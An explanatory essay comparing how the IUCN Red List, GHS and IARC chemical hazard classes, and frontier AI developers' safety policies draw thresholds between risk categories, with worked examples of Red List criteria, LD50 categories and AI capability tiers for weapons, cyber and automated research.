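# What AI risk tiers can learn from the classification of threatened species and hazardous chemicals

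## What do the Red List, chemical hazard classes and AI risk tiers classify?

Several fields keep official lists that sort things into a few ordered classes of danger. Conservation scientists sort species by how likely they are to die out. Chemical regulators and manufacturers sort substances by the harm they can do to people and the environment. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have sorted them by their potential to help someone cause a catastrophe or to cause one on their own. The classes are called categories for species and chemicals, and usually tiers for AI models. In each case, an assessor compares evidence with a written rule, called a criterion. A threshold is the value or description that separates one class from the next.

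The people who run the Red List and chemical hazard classes have had decades to learn what goes wrong when they must classify something using poor data and the result affects someone financially, while AI developers have had about three years. How much of the older systems' practice AI developers can use depends on what each system measures, and the systems measure rather different things.

### The Red List

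The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a membership body of governments and civil-society groups, began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, in volumes called Red Data Books. By the 1980s its Species Survival Commission, a network of specialists, wanted a more consistent and transparent method, and in 1987 the commission's steering committee put the biologist Georgina Mace in charge of developing one. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), most of whom belong to the commission, describe what followed in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*. A first proposal came out in 1991, hundreds of members reviewed and tested it, and the IUCN Council adopted the new system in 1994. Two years later, at an IUCN congress, people questioned whether the criteria worked for commercially exploited marine species, which led to another review and a revised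 version in 2001. IUCN has not changed the categories and criteria since then, but it has updated the guidelines for applying them 16 times.

There are nine categories. Seven of them form a scale:

- Extinct, such as the slender-billed curlew, a shorebird last recorded in Morocco in 1995.
- Extinct in the Wild, for species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation or outside their natural range. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, was in this position in the 1970s.
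- Critically Endangered.
- Endangered.
- Vulnerable.
- Near Threatened, for species that come close to one of the three categories above it.
- Least Concern.

IUCN calls a species "threatened" only if it is Critically Endangered, Endangered or Vulnerable. Two other categories are outside the scale of extinction risk. Data Deficient is for species with too little information to assess, and Not Evaluated is for species that nobody has yet assessed against the criteria.

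Thousands of scientists, largely unpaid, assess species for the Red List, supported by a small central Red List Unit. The conservation partnership BirdLife International is the standing assessor for birds. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that BirdLife's latest round took nine years and covered 11,185 species, and that the whole list then held 172,620 species, 48,646 of them threatened. The December 2026 update raised those totals to 180,090 and 50,633, according to Nitnaware's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* (2026). The threatened share is 28 per cent in both cases, but this is a poor guide to life on Earth as a whole because the assessed species are far from a random sample. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, vertebrates made up 38 per cent of the list in 2025, while it included only a tiny fraction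 of the world's fungi and arthropods.

### Chemical hazard classes

Before the 2000s, a chemical could be classified as flammable or carcinogenic in one country but not another, and exporters needed a different label for each market. Governments at the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development called for a single system. The International Labour Organization, the OECD and the UN's experts on transporting dangerous goods led the technical work, drawing mainly on existing rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union and on the UN's model regulations for transport. The resulting Globally Harmonized System, or GHS, was first published in 2003, and a UN committee revises it every two years.

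The GHS has a separate hazard class for each kind of harm rather than a single scale of danger. Most classes have their own categories, with Category 1 the most severe. The tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) has chapters on 17 physical hazards (such as explosives and flammable liquids), ten health hazards (such as acute toxicity and carcinogenicity) and two environmental hazards. A solvent can therefore be in a severe category for flammability and a milder one for acute toxicity, whereas a species gets one global category on the Red List.

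The GHS has no legal force until a government writes it into law. The EU did so in 2008 with its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, known as CLP. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, aligned its hazard communication standard with the GHS in 2012. The procedure in OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.1200* has three steps: find the relevant data on a chemical, review them to identify its hazards, then decide whether it is hazardous and to what degree. OSHA doesn't require classifiers to test the chemical, and one aim of the GHS was to reduce the need for testing.

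The company that makes or imports a chemical usually classifies it. This is called self-classification. For some substances, EU law sets a harmonised classification that every supplier must use.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, separately convenes panels of scientists to grade the evidence that an agent, such as a chemical, virus, occupation or food, causes cancer. IARC's groups are easy to misread because they rank agents by the strength of this evidence, not by how much cancer they cause. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in the top group because the evidence is convincing for both, though smoking kills far more people. IARC has no regulatory power, but regulators rely on its work. US manufacturers, for example, must state on a chemical's safety data sheet whether IARC has found it to be a potential carcinogen.

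### AI risk tiers

The AI tiers come from safety policies that companies write for themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

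Under a typical policy, the developer first writes down a threat model, meaning a plausible route by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. It then describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that route possible, and this description becomes a capability threshold. The developer tests its models against the threshold, usually during training as well as before and after release. When a model reaches the threshold or comes near it, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Some safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and access restrictions, limit misuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

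The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A model has a separate tier for each, so in this respect the AI tiers resemble the GHS more than the Red List.

The policies have little else in common. Only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. Cohere's and NVIDIA's focus more on risks in particular uses than on catastrophes, and xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on benchmark scores where most of the others use descriptions. The companies also name and number their tiers differently, and no body standardizes them as the UN committee does for chemical hazard classes. Law has begun to impose some structure. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how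 they define and assess their thresholds. Both let the developer decide where each tier begins.

### Hazard, risk and capability

Safety regulators distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is in practice and how severe it would be. Concentrated acid is as corrosive in a locked store as on a kitchen table, so the hazard is the same, but the risk is much greater in the kitchen.

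Chemical categories measure hazard. Under OSHA's appendix, "only the intrinsic hazardous properties of chemicals are considered". This is because no authority can regulate every chemical one by one, according to the United Nations text. The system instead passes information down the supply chain and leaves protective measures to be set where people handle the product. The rule has exceptions. A US classifier may leave a chemical unclassified if conclusive data show that the body cannot take it up (that it is not "biologically available"). The GHS also has an annex on labelling consumer products by the likelihood of injury, which is a measure of risk.

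The Red List measures a species' risk of extinction under current conditions and apparent trends. The species is the potential victim, whereas a chemical or an AI model is the potential source of harm. Protection can therefore improve a species' category, as it did when the sei whale moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in December 2026. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) gives estimates of about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s and about 45,000 now, after most hunting stopped. The population may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level. Whales are as easy to kill with a harpoon as before, and the improvement in category owes a great deal to the decline in hunting. Expected threats also affect a species' category. The emperor penguin is now Endangered largely because changes in sea ice are projected to halve its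 population by the 2080s, as IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) explains.

A Red List category doesn't show what would happen to a species if its protection lapsed. Until 2022, the guidelines allowed assessors to list a low-risk species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation work. Akçakaya and colleagues report that IUCN ended this practice because species in any category may depend on such work, so the label confused a scale meant for extinction risk. A separate assessment, the Green Status of Species, now covers how much a species depends on conservation and how far it is from full recovery.

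AI tiers mostly classify hazard. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets its levels at the point where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Under such a rule, adding a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not lower a model's tier, though the filter may allow the company to release the model. Applying the same principle to the sei whale would mean assessing it as if the whaling bans did not exist.

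Capability is still difficult to treat as a hazard. Toxicity depends on the substance and the body that takes it in, but much of what the AI policies describe is help given to a person, which also depends on that person's skill and the other tools available. Some policies also let safeguards affect the tier. Microsoft's lowest level for weapons of mass destruction, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes a model that "does not respond" to queries about such attacks. A model might not respond because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. The EU code asks for tiers based on capability but lets developers add estimates of risk.

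### What a category sets in motion

A Red List category does not formally oblige anyone to act. IUCN itself warns against using categories as the sole means of setting priorities, including for funding. The warning makes sense, because a category describes a species' risk of extinction but not what saving it would cost or whether the attempt would work. Funders and governments still use the categories heavily. Akçakaya and colleagues list donors such as the Global Environment Facility that rely on them to allocate money, governments that draw on them when deciding which species to protect by law, and companies that use them to screen their operations. The categories also inform proposals to change the lists of species covered by CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade.

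A chemical's hazard category legally determines the pictogram, signal word and warnings on its label, and it informs the safety data sheet that goes to employers. The EU also generally bans the sale to the public of substances in the higher categories for causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, either on their own or in mixtures above set concentrations.

Reaching an AI tier can delay a model's release. Under its policy as of December 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model at its "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development. Of the twelve policies, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have them for halting development.

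The greater the consequences of a category, the more reason people have to contest it. Somebody who dislikes a result can change the facts, by protecting the species or reformulating the product. It is often easier to challenge the classification, by disputing the data, choosing a more favourable test or arguing for a different reading of the rule. People may push for a more severe category or a milder one. Conservationists have objected to improvements in a species' Red List status because they feared that protection would be cut back. A chemical manufacturer more often wants a milder category, since a severe one can lose it customers or a whole market.

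Like chemical manufacturers, AI developers classify their own products, but fewer outsiders can check the result. The company trains the model, runs or commissions the tests, assigns the tier, and bears the cost if the release is delayed. All twelve policies provide for some oversight, for example by a board or third parties. But outsiders can examine a model before release only if the company gives them access, whereas a rival team can count whales itself and a regulator can buy a solvent and have it tested.

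## How do the Red List and chemical rules draw the line between categories?

*IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2012) sets out five criteria, lettered A to E, each with numerical thresholds for Critically Endangered, Endangered and Vulnerable. Anyone who doubts a species' category can compare its data with the thresholds themselves. Chemical regulators also publish their thresholds. They use numbers for poisons, but for substances that cause cancer they describe how convincing the evidence is.

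### Criteria A to E

These are the main thresholds. Criteria B and C have further conditions, which come after the table.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population reduction over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 80% or more | 50% or more | 30% or more |
| A, if the causes are reversible, understood and over | 90% or more | 70% or more | 50% or more |
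| B. Small range: extent of occurrence | under 100 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 20,000 km² |
| B. Small range: area of occupancy | under 10 km² | under 500 km² | under 2,000 km² |
| C. Small and declining population (mature individuals) | under 250 | under 2,500 | under 10,000 |
| D. Very small population (mature individuals) | under 50 | under 250 | under 1,000 |
| E. Calculated probability of extinction | 50% in ten years or three generations | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 10% in 100 years |

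The higher thresholds under criterion A apply only to past declines whose cause is understood, reversible and no longer active. A reduction of 50 to 70 per cent, like the one estimated for the sei whale, is enough for Endangered if the cause may be continuing, but only for Vulnerable if all three conditions are met.

Assessors may also project a decline up to 100 years ahead, or use a period that spans the past and future. The emperor penguin population is projected to halve, which meets the 50 per cent threshold for Endangered.

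For criterion B there are two ways to measure a range. The extent of occurrence is the area inside the shortest boundary that encloses every site where the species lives, and it can include a lot of unsuitable land. The area of occupancy is the part that the species actually occupies, which assessors measure by counting occupied squares on a grid. A small range is not enough on its own, which makes sense, because many island plants have always had one. The species must also meet two of these conditions:

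- It is severely fragmented, or lives at very few locations (one for Critically Endangered, up to five for Endangered, up to ten for Vulnerable). A location is an area in which a single event could rapidly affect every individual.
- Its range, habitat or numbers are still declining.
- Its range or numbers fluctuate extremely, typically by more than a factor of ten.

Criterion C is similar but applies to small populations instead of small ranges. A population of under 2,500 mature individuals is Endangered if it is declining by at least 20 per cent within five years or two generations, whichever is longer. A slower decline also qualifies if at least 95 per cent of the mature individuals are in one subpopulation, if no subpopulation has more than 250, or if their number fluctuates extremely.

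A species can qualify under criterion D if its population is very small, even if it isn't declining. It can also be Vulnerable under D if it has a tiny range, typically under 20 km² or no more than five locations, and human activity or a chance event could make it Critically Endangered or extinct in a very short time. Criterion E is the only one stated as a probability of extinction. Assessors usually calculate that probability with a population model, but they seldom have enough data for one.

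### One criterion is enough

A species needs to meet only one criterion to be threatened, and assessors list it in the highest category it reaches under any of them. A frog that meets criteria A, B and C at the Endangered level, but only criterion A at the Critically Endangered level, is listed as Critically Endangered under criterion A. Every threatened listing includes a code for the criteria met, such as "Vulnerable C2a(ii)", so a critic can see which claim to check.

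*Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2024) compares this rule to emergency medicine, where doctors respond to a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging it with the healthy signs. If assessors averaged the five criteria, a population's large size could offset its collapse.

The rule also lets assessors classify species that nobody has counted. Population data are often missing for fishes, invertebrates and plants, but a botanist who knows where a plant grows, and that its habitat is fragmented and shrinking, can use criterion B. Akçakaya and colleagues report that this is the most widely used criterion and that its use is increasing. Researchers have also used deforestation data to infer population declines in forest species under criterion A. Because the criteria concern symptoms, assessors can classify a species without knowing why it is declining.

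Testing more criteria also gives a species more chances to meet one by mistake. If each of four criteria had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly classifying a safe species as threatened, and the errors were independent, the combined error rate would be about 19 per cent. Real errors overlap, so the combined rate would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. IUCN similarly explains that species qualify under criteria A to D more often than under E because it is easier to meet at least one of four criteria than one particular criterion.

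Poorly known species carry the opposite risk, because assessors with data for only one or two criteria can easily miss a species that ought to be on the list. IUCN gives this as a reason for making the thresholds in criteria A to D more cautious than those in E. But the guidelines cite mixed evidence on whether they are cautious. In some studies A to D were stricter than E, while in others they were not very precautionary, especially when data were limited.

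### Why the thresholds are where they are

There is no theoretical reason for Endangered to begin at a 50 per cent decline rather than 45. IUCN admits in the criteria that "no formal justification for these values exists". The drafters consulted widely, then set the levels separately for each criterion but against a common standard, aiming for broad consistency.

The later guidelines still reject the charge that the thresholds are arbitrary. Extinction risk is continuous, so dividing it into categories requires choosing thresholds, and IUCN gives practical reasons for its choices. One is that conservationists would learn little from the Critically Endangered category if it contained nearly every species or almost none. In the groups that scientists have assessed completely or sampled at random, the share of species in each threatened category is neither very small nor very large.

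The other reasons concern what people can measure. The highest threshold under criterion A is 90 per cent because, with a figure closer to 100, a species might die out before anyone could list it as Critically Endangered. In the current version, IUCN raised the lowest threshold from 20 to 30 per cent so that assessors could better distinguish real declines from natural fluctuations, and spaced the rest roughly evenly between 30 and 90.

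The grid used to measure a species' area of occupancy limits how low the threshold can be set. IUCN recommends 4 km² squares (2 by 2 km), so a species under the 10 km² threshold for Critically Endangered occupies two squares at most. A much lower threshold would require a finer grid, and the records for many species are too coarse for that.

These are sensible reasons for choosing round numbers, but they don't show that species on either side of a threshold face very different odds of extinction. Other thresholds could have spread species across the categories just as conveniently. Evidence that the categories predict extinction has to come from separate tests, such as applying the criteria to species whose fate is already known.

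Another reason to keep the thresholds now in use is that moving one would reclassify species whose situation had not changed. Akçakaya and colleagues want anyone proposing a new threshold to show that it has a causal and statistical link to extinction over the next 10 to 100 years, and to measure that link without relying on the existing categories. The proposer would also have to consider false alarms, since a rule that included every species at risk might also include many at negligible risk. Akçakaya and colleagues know of no major proposal that meets these conditions. Most of them belong to the commission that maintains the criteria, so they are hardly neutral, but a critic could still accept their conditions.

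### A threshold works only with its own measurement

A Red List threshold is valid only if the assessor measures the quantity as the rules define it. For example, a declining, fragmented plant might grow at 150 small, widely scattered sites, no two in the same grid square. On the 2 km grid that the rules require, its area of occupancy is 600 km², which makes it Vulnerable. The same plant would occupy 150 km² on a grid of 1 km squares, small enough for Endangered, and 1.5 km² on a grid of 100-metre squares, far below the threshold for Critically Endangered.

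IUCN warned in the criteria that the choice of scale could bias the results, but thought no strict rule could suit every species. The guidelines later supplied such a rule, a 2 km reference grid, which Akçakaya and colleagues date to updates in 2003 and 2017. Because the criteria don't include this rule, an assessor who followed them alone could still choose a different grid. Akçakaya and colleagues mention requiring a standard grid as an example of a minor change IUCN could make to the criteria.

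Counting animals depends on definitions too. The population thresholds apply to mature individuals, those capable of reproducing. IUCN gives the example of a population with 100 males and 500 females. If the species is monogamous, 400 of the females have no mate, and the number of mature individuals may be as low as 200, which is Endangered under criterion D. If males mate with several females, the number could approach 600, which is Vulnerable. If another 400 males could have bred but did not in the survey year, the total is 1,000, just too many for the species to qualify as Vulnerable.

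Some conventions are rougher. Most of a fungus is usually hidden underground, so assessors may count each visible fruiting body as ten mature individuals if the bodies are at least ten metres apart. The threshold of 1,000 mature individuals then corresponds to 100 fruiting bodies.

The rules also specify what kind of evidence is good enough. Under criterion A, assessors may use a suspected decline, for instance one based on the spread of a disease. Criterion D requires at least a population estimate calculated from observations, so a guess that 40 animals remain does not qualify, even though 40 is below the threshold of 50. An acceptable estimate may still be uncertain, and separate rules cover how assessors handle that uncertainty.

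According to IUCN, most mistakes and misconceptions about the thresholds come from not considering the definitions properly. A common error is to compare a decline directly with criterion A's thresholds when it was measured over a different period from the one the criterion specifies.

### Scaling by generation length

Criterion A has the same percentage thresholds for voles and albatrosses, but the number of years over which a decline is measured depends on the species' generation length, which is the average age of the parents of newborn individuals. When adults die at a constant rate and their fertility doesn't change with age, IUCN lets assessors approximate generation length as the age at first breeding plus one divided by the yearly death rate. For a seabird that first breeds at five and then has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, the generation length is 5 + 1/0.05, or 25 years.

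Three generations of this bird take 75 years. If its population falls by a steady 1 per cent a year, the fraction left at the end is 0.99 to the power of 75, or about 0.47. The reduction is about 53 per cent, so the bird is Endangered.

A vole with a generation length of one year is different. Three generations would take only three years, so the ten-year minimum applies. After ten years of the same decline about 90 per cent of the voles remain. The reduction is slightly under 10 per cent, and the vole is not threatened under criterion A. To reach the thresholds, it would have to decline much faster than the bird:

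| Reduction needed | Yearly decline over 10 years | Yearly decline over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Vulnerable) | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% (Endangered) | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 80% (Critically Endangered) | 14.9% | 2.1% |

Surveys seldom span exactly three generations, so assessors often have to convert what they measured. For a decline at a constant yearly rate, the formula is:

Reduction = 1 − (later count ÷ earlier count)^(three generations ÷ years between counts)

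In an example from IUCN's guidelines, the population of a species with 20-year generations falls from 20,000 to 14,000 in 20 years. This 30 per cent drop looks like Vulnerable, but the reduction must be measured over three generations, or 60 years. At a constant rate of decline, the reduction over that period is 65.7 per cent (1 − 0.7³). The species is therefore Endangered, provided that the assessor can justify assuming a constant rate.

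The Red List allows a vole to decline faster than a seabird. Akçakaya and colleagues defend this by arguing that any species can collapse quickly if people destroy its habitat or overexploit it, but a species with long generations can only recover slowly. They are replying in part to a 2025 article by the biologist Edgar, which suggested measuring every decline over the same fixed period. They say this would understate the risk to long-lived species.

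That is a good argument for giving the seabird a longer period. But after 75 years of the same decline, the vole population would also be down by 53 per cent, without ever qualifying as threatened under criterion A. Other criteria might eventually apply, but perhaps not soon. A population of a million that shrinks by 1 per cent a year takes about 460 years to fall below 10,000, the upper limit for criterion C. Criterion B could apply earlier if the vole's range became small enough.

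Scaling also causes a problem for species that people hunt or fish. Exploitation tends to reduce the average age of a population, which shortens its generation length. Suppose that fishing cut the generation length of a species from 25 years to 15. The period for criterion A would shrink from 75 years to 45, and a 1 per cent yearly decline would add up to only 36 per cent. Overfishing would have moved the species from Endangered to Vulnerable, and the lower category might encourage more fishing. IUCN therefore requires assessors to use the generation length from before the exploitation began.

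### Poisons: how small a dose kills

Chemical classifiers also compare measurements with thresholds, at least for some kinds of harm. According to OSHA, the data determine the category directly in some hazard classes, while in others an expert has to weigh all the evidence together. Acute toxicity, the harm from a single dose or a few hours' exposure, is close to the first type.

The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rat is the preferred animal for substances that people might swallow. The oral thresholds are:

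- Category 1: up to 5 mg/kg
- Category 2: above 5 and up to 50 mg/kg
- Category 3: above 50 and up to 300 mg/kg
- Category 4: above 300 and up to 2,000 mg/kg

A lower LD50 means a more potent poison. If people were exactly as sensitive as rats, the dose that would kill half of 70 kg adults would be at most 350 milligrams for a Category 1 substance and between 21 and 140 grams for a Category 4 substance. The GHS also has an optional Category 5, up to 5,000 mg/kg, which the United States does not use. According to eCFR's *Hazard communication*, the US rule mainly follows the seventh revision of the GHS. The UN has revised the system since.

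Under the chemical rules, a test result can be compared with a threshold only if both use the same exposure time. For gases, the thresholds refer to the concentration that kills half the animals in a four-hour test. Some older tests lasted one hour, and OSHA tells classifiers to divide those results by two. A one-hour result of 800 parts per million becomes 400, which puts the gas in Category 2. Without the correction, it would fall in Category 3, which runs from 500 to 2,500. For dusts and mists, classifiers divide one-hour results by four.

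Chemical rules set separate thresholds for swallowing, skin contact and inhalation, and a product can be in a different category for each. If a mixture is toxic by several routes, its pictogram and signal word must reflect the most severe category. The Red List similarly places a species in the highest category it reaches.

Because potency is measured as a number, classifiers can also calculate the category of an untested mixture from its ingredients. They divide each toxic ingredient's percentage by its LD50, add up the results, and divide 100 by the total. For example, a poison with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg is in Category 3. A solution of 10 per cent poison in water has an estimated LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 4. At 4 per cent, the estimate is 2,500 mg/kg, which is too high for any US category. Ingredients of unknown toxicity need a separate rule.

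Some lines depend on whether harm is reversible rather than on potency. For eye damage, the United Nations text puts irreversible effects in Category 1 and reversible ones in Category 2. Classifiers can put a substance in Category 1 without testing it on eyes if its pH is 2 or below or 11.5 or above and it has a significant reserve of acid or alkali. But they may not conclude from a pH between those values that a substance is harmless, because properties other than acidity or alkalinity can injure eyes. Similarly, meeting the Red List's criterion B is enough to classify a species as threatened, but a species that fails it may still qualify under another criterion.

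### Carcinogens: how good the evidence is

Classifiers grade substances that cause cancer by how strong the evidence is. The GHS has two main categories and splits the upper one:

- Category 1A: known human carcinogens, largely on evidence from people.
- Category 1B: presumed human carcinogens, largely on evidence from animals.
- Category 2: suspected human carcinogens, where the evidence from people or animals is not convincing enough for Category 1.

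IARC has a similar scale for the agents that its panels review:

- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans. The panel usually has sufficient evidence from studies of people.
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic. A typical case has limited evidence from people and sufficient evidence from animals.
- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic. A typical case has limited evidence from people or sufficient evidence from animals, but not both.
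- Group 3: not classifiable, generally because the evidence is inadequate.

IARC's panels also consider how an agent acts in the body, and strong evidence of this kind can move it to a higher group. IARC's groups don't match the GHS categories exactly. A substance with convincing evidence from animals and none from people would normally be in the upper GHS category, as 1B, but only in IARC's Group 2B.

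Classifiers have no formula for weighing the evidence. OSHA's general principles for health hazards give good human data precedence over other data. But a sound positive result in animals still counts when there are no known human cases, because even a well-designed study of people may be too small to detect a rare effect. One positive study can be enough if it is well conducted and its results are statistically and biologically significant. But a substance should not be classified if it harms animals through a mechanism that people don't have. For instance, some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats because of a protein that humans don't produce.

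None of these definitions includes a dose. A weak carcinogen that epidemiologists have studied for decades can be in the top group, while a potent one tested only in animals is in a lower group. An agent can also move up because of a new study, without becoming more dangerous. Confusingly, the GHS uses the same numbers to rank potency and evidence, so Category 1 means high potency for a poison but strong evidence that it causes cancer for a carcinogen.

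The public understandably gets confused. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, headlines around the world compared bacon with cigarettes. IARC responded by citing estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, and tobacco about a million.

The words for the lower groups can mislead as well. "Probably" and "possibly" sound like odds, but IARC attaches no numerical probability to either. In 2023 it placed the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B, on limited evidence. On the same day, a separate international committee on food additives left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70 kg adult would need to drink roughly nine to fourteen cans of diet soda a day to exceed that. Many people thought the two announcements contradicted each other, but IARC was assessing whether aspartame might cause cancer, while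 the committee was assessing how much is safe to consume.

IARC defends its practice by having its panels identify hazards and leaving the estimation of risk to national regulators, who know how exposed their own populations are. A hazard can be worth identifying even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be widespread, poorly documented, or likely to increase if someone finds a new use for the substance. Potency can also be hard to establish. Toxicologists can feed rats measured doses of a chemical, but IARC's Group 1 also includes work as a firefighter, which has no obvious unit of dose. If panels had to establish potency first, they would often have to delay warnings about things they already knew could cause cancer.

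Some toxicologists argue that a scale that puts processed meat and mustard gas in the same group is of little use to anyone deciding what to avoid. I think such a grouping is defensible for readers who will go on to estimate the risk, but much harder to defend on a label or in a headline, where most readers stop at the category.

The EU does consider potency when it sets how much of a carcinogen makes a whole mixture count as carcinogenic. The usual limit for a Category 1 carcinogen is 0.1 per cent, but for benzo[a]pyrene, a potent one found in coal tar, it is 0.01 per cent.

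## How are the lines between AI risk tiers drawn?

AI developers describe most of their thresholds in words, which an assessor has to interpret before comparing a model with them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and one concerns automated research.

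Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. Anthropic's earlier policy attached required safeguards to each capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy attaches a list of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a list of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

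### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people with modest skills or resources make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's wording comes from its April 2025 framework. Google DeepMind's comes from the September 2025 version of its framework, which sets one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | OpenAI (High) | Anthropic (non-novel weapons) | Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) |
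|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" | "uplift" in reference scenarios |
| What it lets them do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain such weapons, and deploy them | Cause additional expected harm |
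| How bad | No figure in the threshold | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "severe scale" |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | Not stated |

A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another. Suppose it can coach a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help spread it. OpenAI would probably rate the model High, since helping someone create the threat is enough. The model might not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that the graduate be able to deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind's assessors would have to consider how well funded the graduate was, which doesn't matter under the other two thresholds.

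The amount of help is even harder to judge. In a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 100 students might complete a difficult laboratory task without the model, and 15 out of 100 with it. The success rate would be five percentage points higher with the model, a relative increase of 50%. None of the three thresholds includes a figure for deciding whether this help is significant or meaningful. Poisons are easier to classify, because a substance with an oral LD50 of 40 mg/kg is in Category 2 however the assessor understands "toxic".

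Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it deliberately leaves this open and asks for a strong argument about safety instead. It accepts the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

For more advanced weapons, Anthropic is more specific. Its threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back their development. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain most of the vague terms:

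- "Well-resourced" means, for example, a budget of millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.
- The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

OpenAI's similar Critical tier applies to a model that can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

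The footnotes leave less room for disagreement about who the attackers are, but an assessor still has to decide whether the model can replace the specialist. Developers have to infer this from safer tasks because they can't ask a team to build the weapon. Two competent assessors could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results.

### "Many hardened" systems

Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical tier for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is finding previously unknown flaws and developing working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI first applied this definition in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model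 Critical.

"Without human intervention" is fairly easy to check, since testers can see whether anyone helped. "Many" is harder to check because it has no number attached. If a model broke into two of the three systems tested, for example, it would be unclear whether that counted as "many". "Hardened" can describe anything from a fully updated web browser to a control system disconnected from the internet.

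OpenAI also uses the word "novel" to help separate its High and Critical tiers. In its April 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach High is to automate complete cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The Critical wording drops "reasonably" and requires a novel attack strategy. A model that uses familiar methods against a well-defended company could plausibly belong in either tier. The choice matters because OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at Critical.

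Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, which refers to additional expected harm, as its weapons threshold does. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a cyber tier at Google DeepMind has no counterpart at Anthropic, even if the two companies' models can do the same things.

### When has AI progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, which developers rarely provide. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI has automated part of the research.

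Anthropic counts progress as doubled when a single year brings the gains that would normally take two. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup, is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so progress has doubled if the gain in a single year is 81-fold.

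The usual yearly gain is 9-fold, and these gains multiply, so two years' progress is 9 squared, or 81-fold, not 18-fold. At 1.5 times the baseline rate, one year's gain would be 9 to the power of 1.5, or 27-fold.

The threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' output, because if computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms must improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain. That would fit three normal years of algorithmic progress into one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual.

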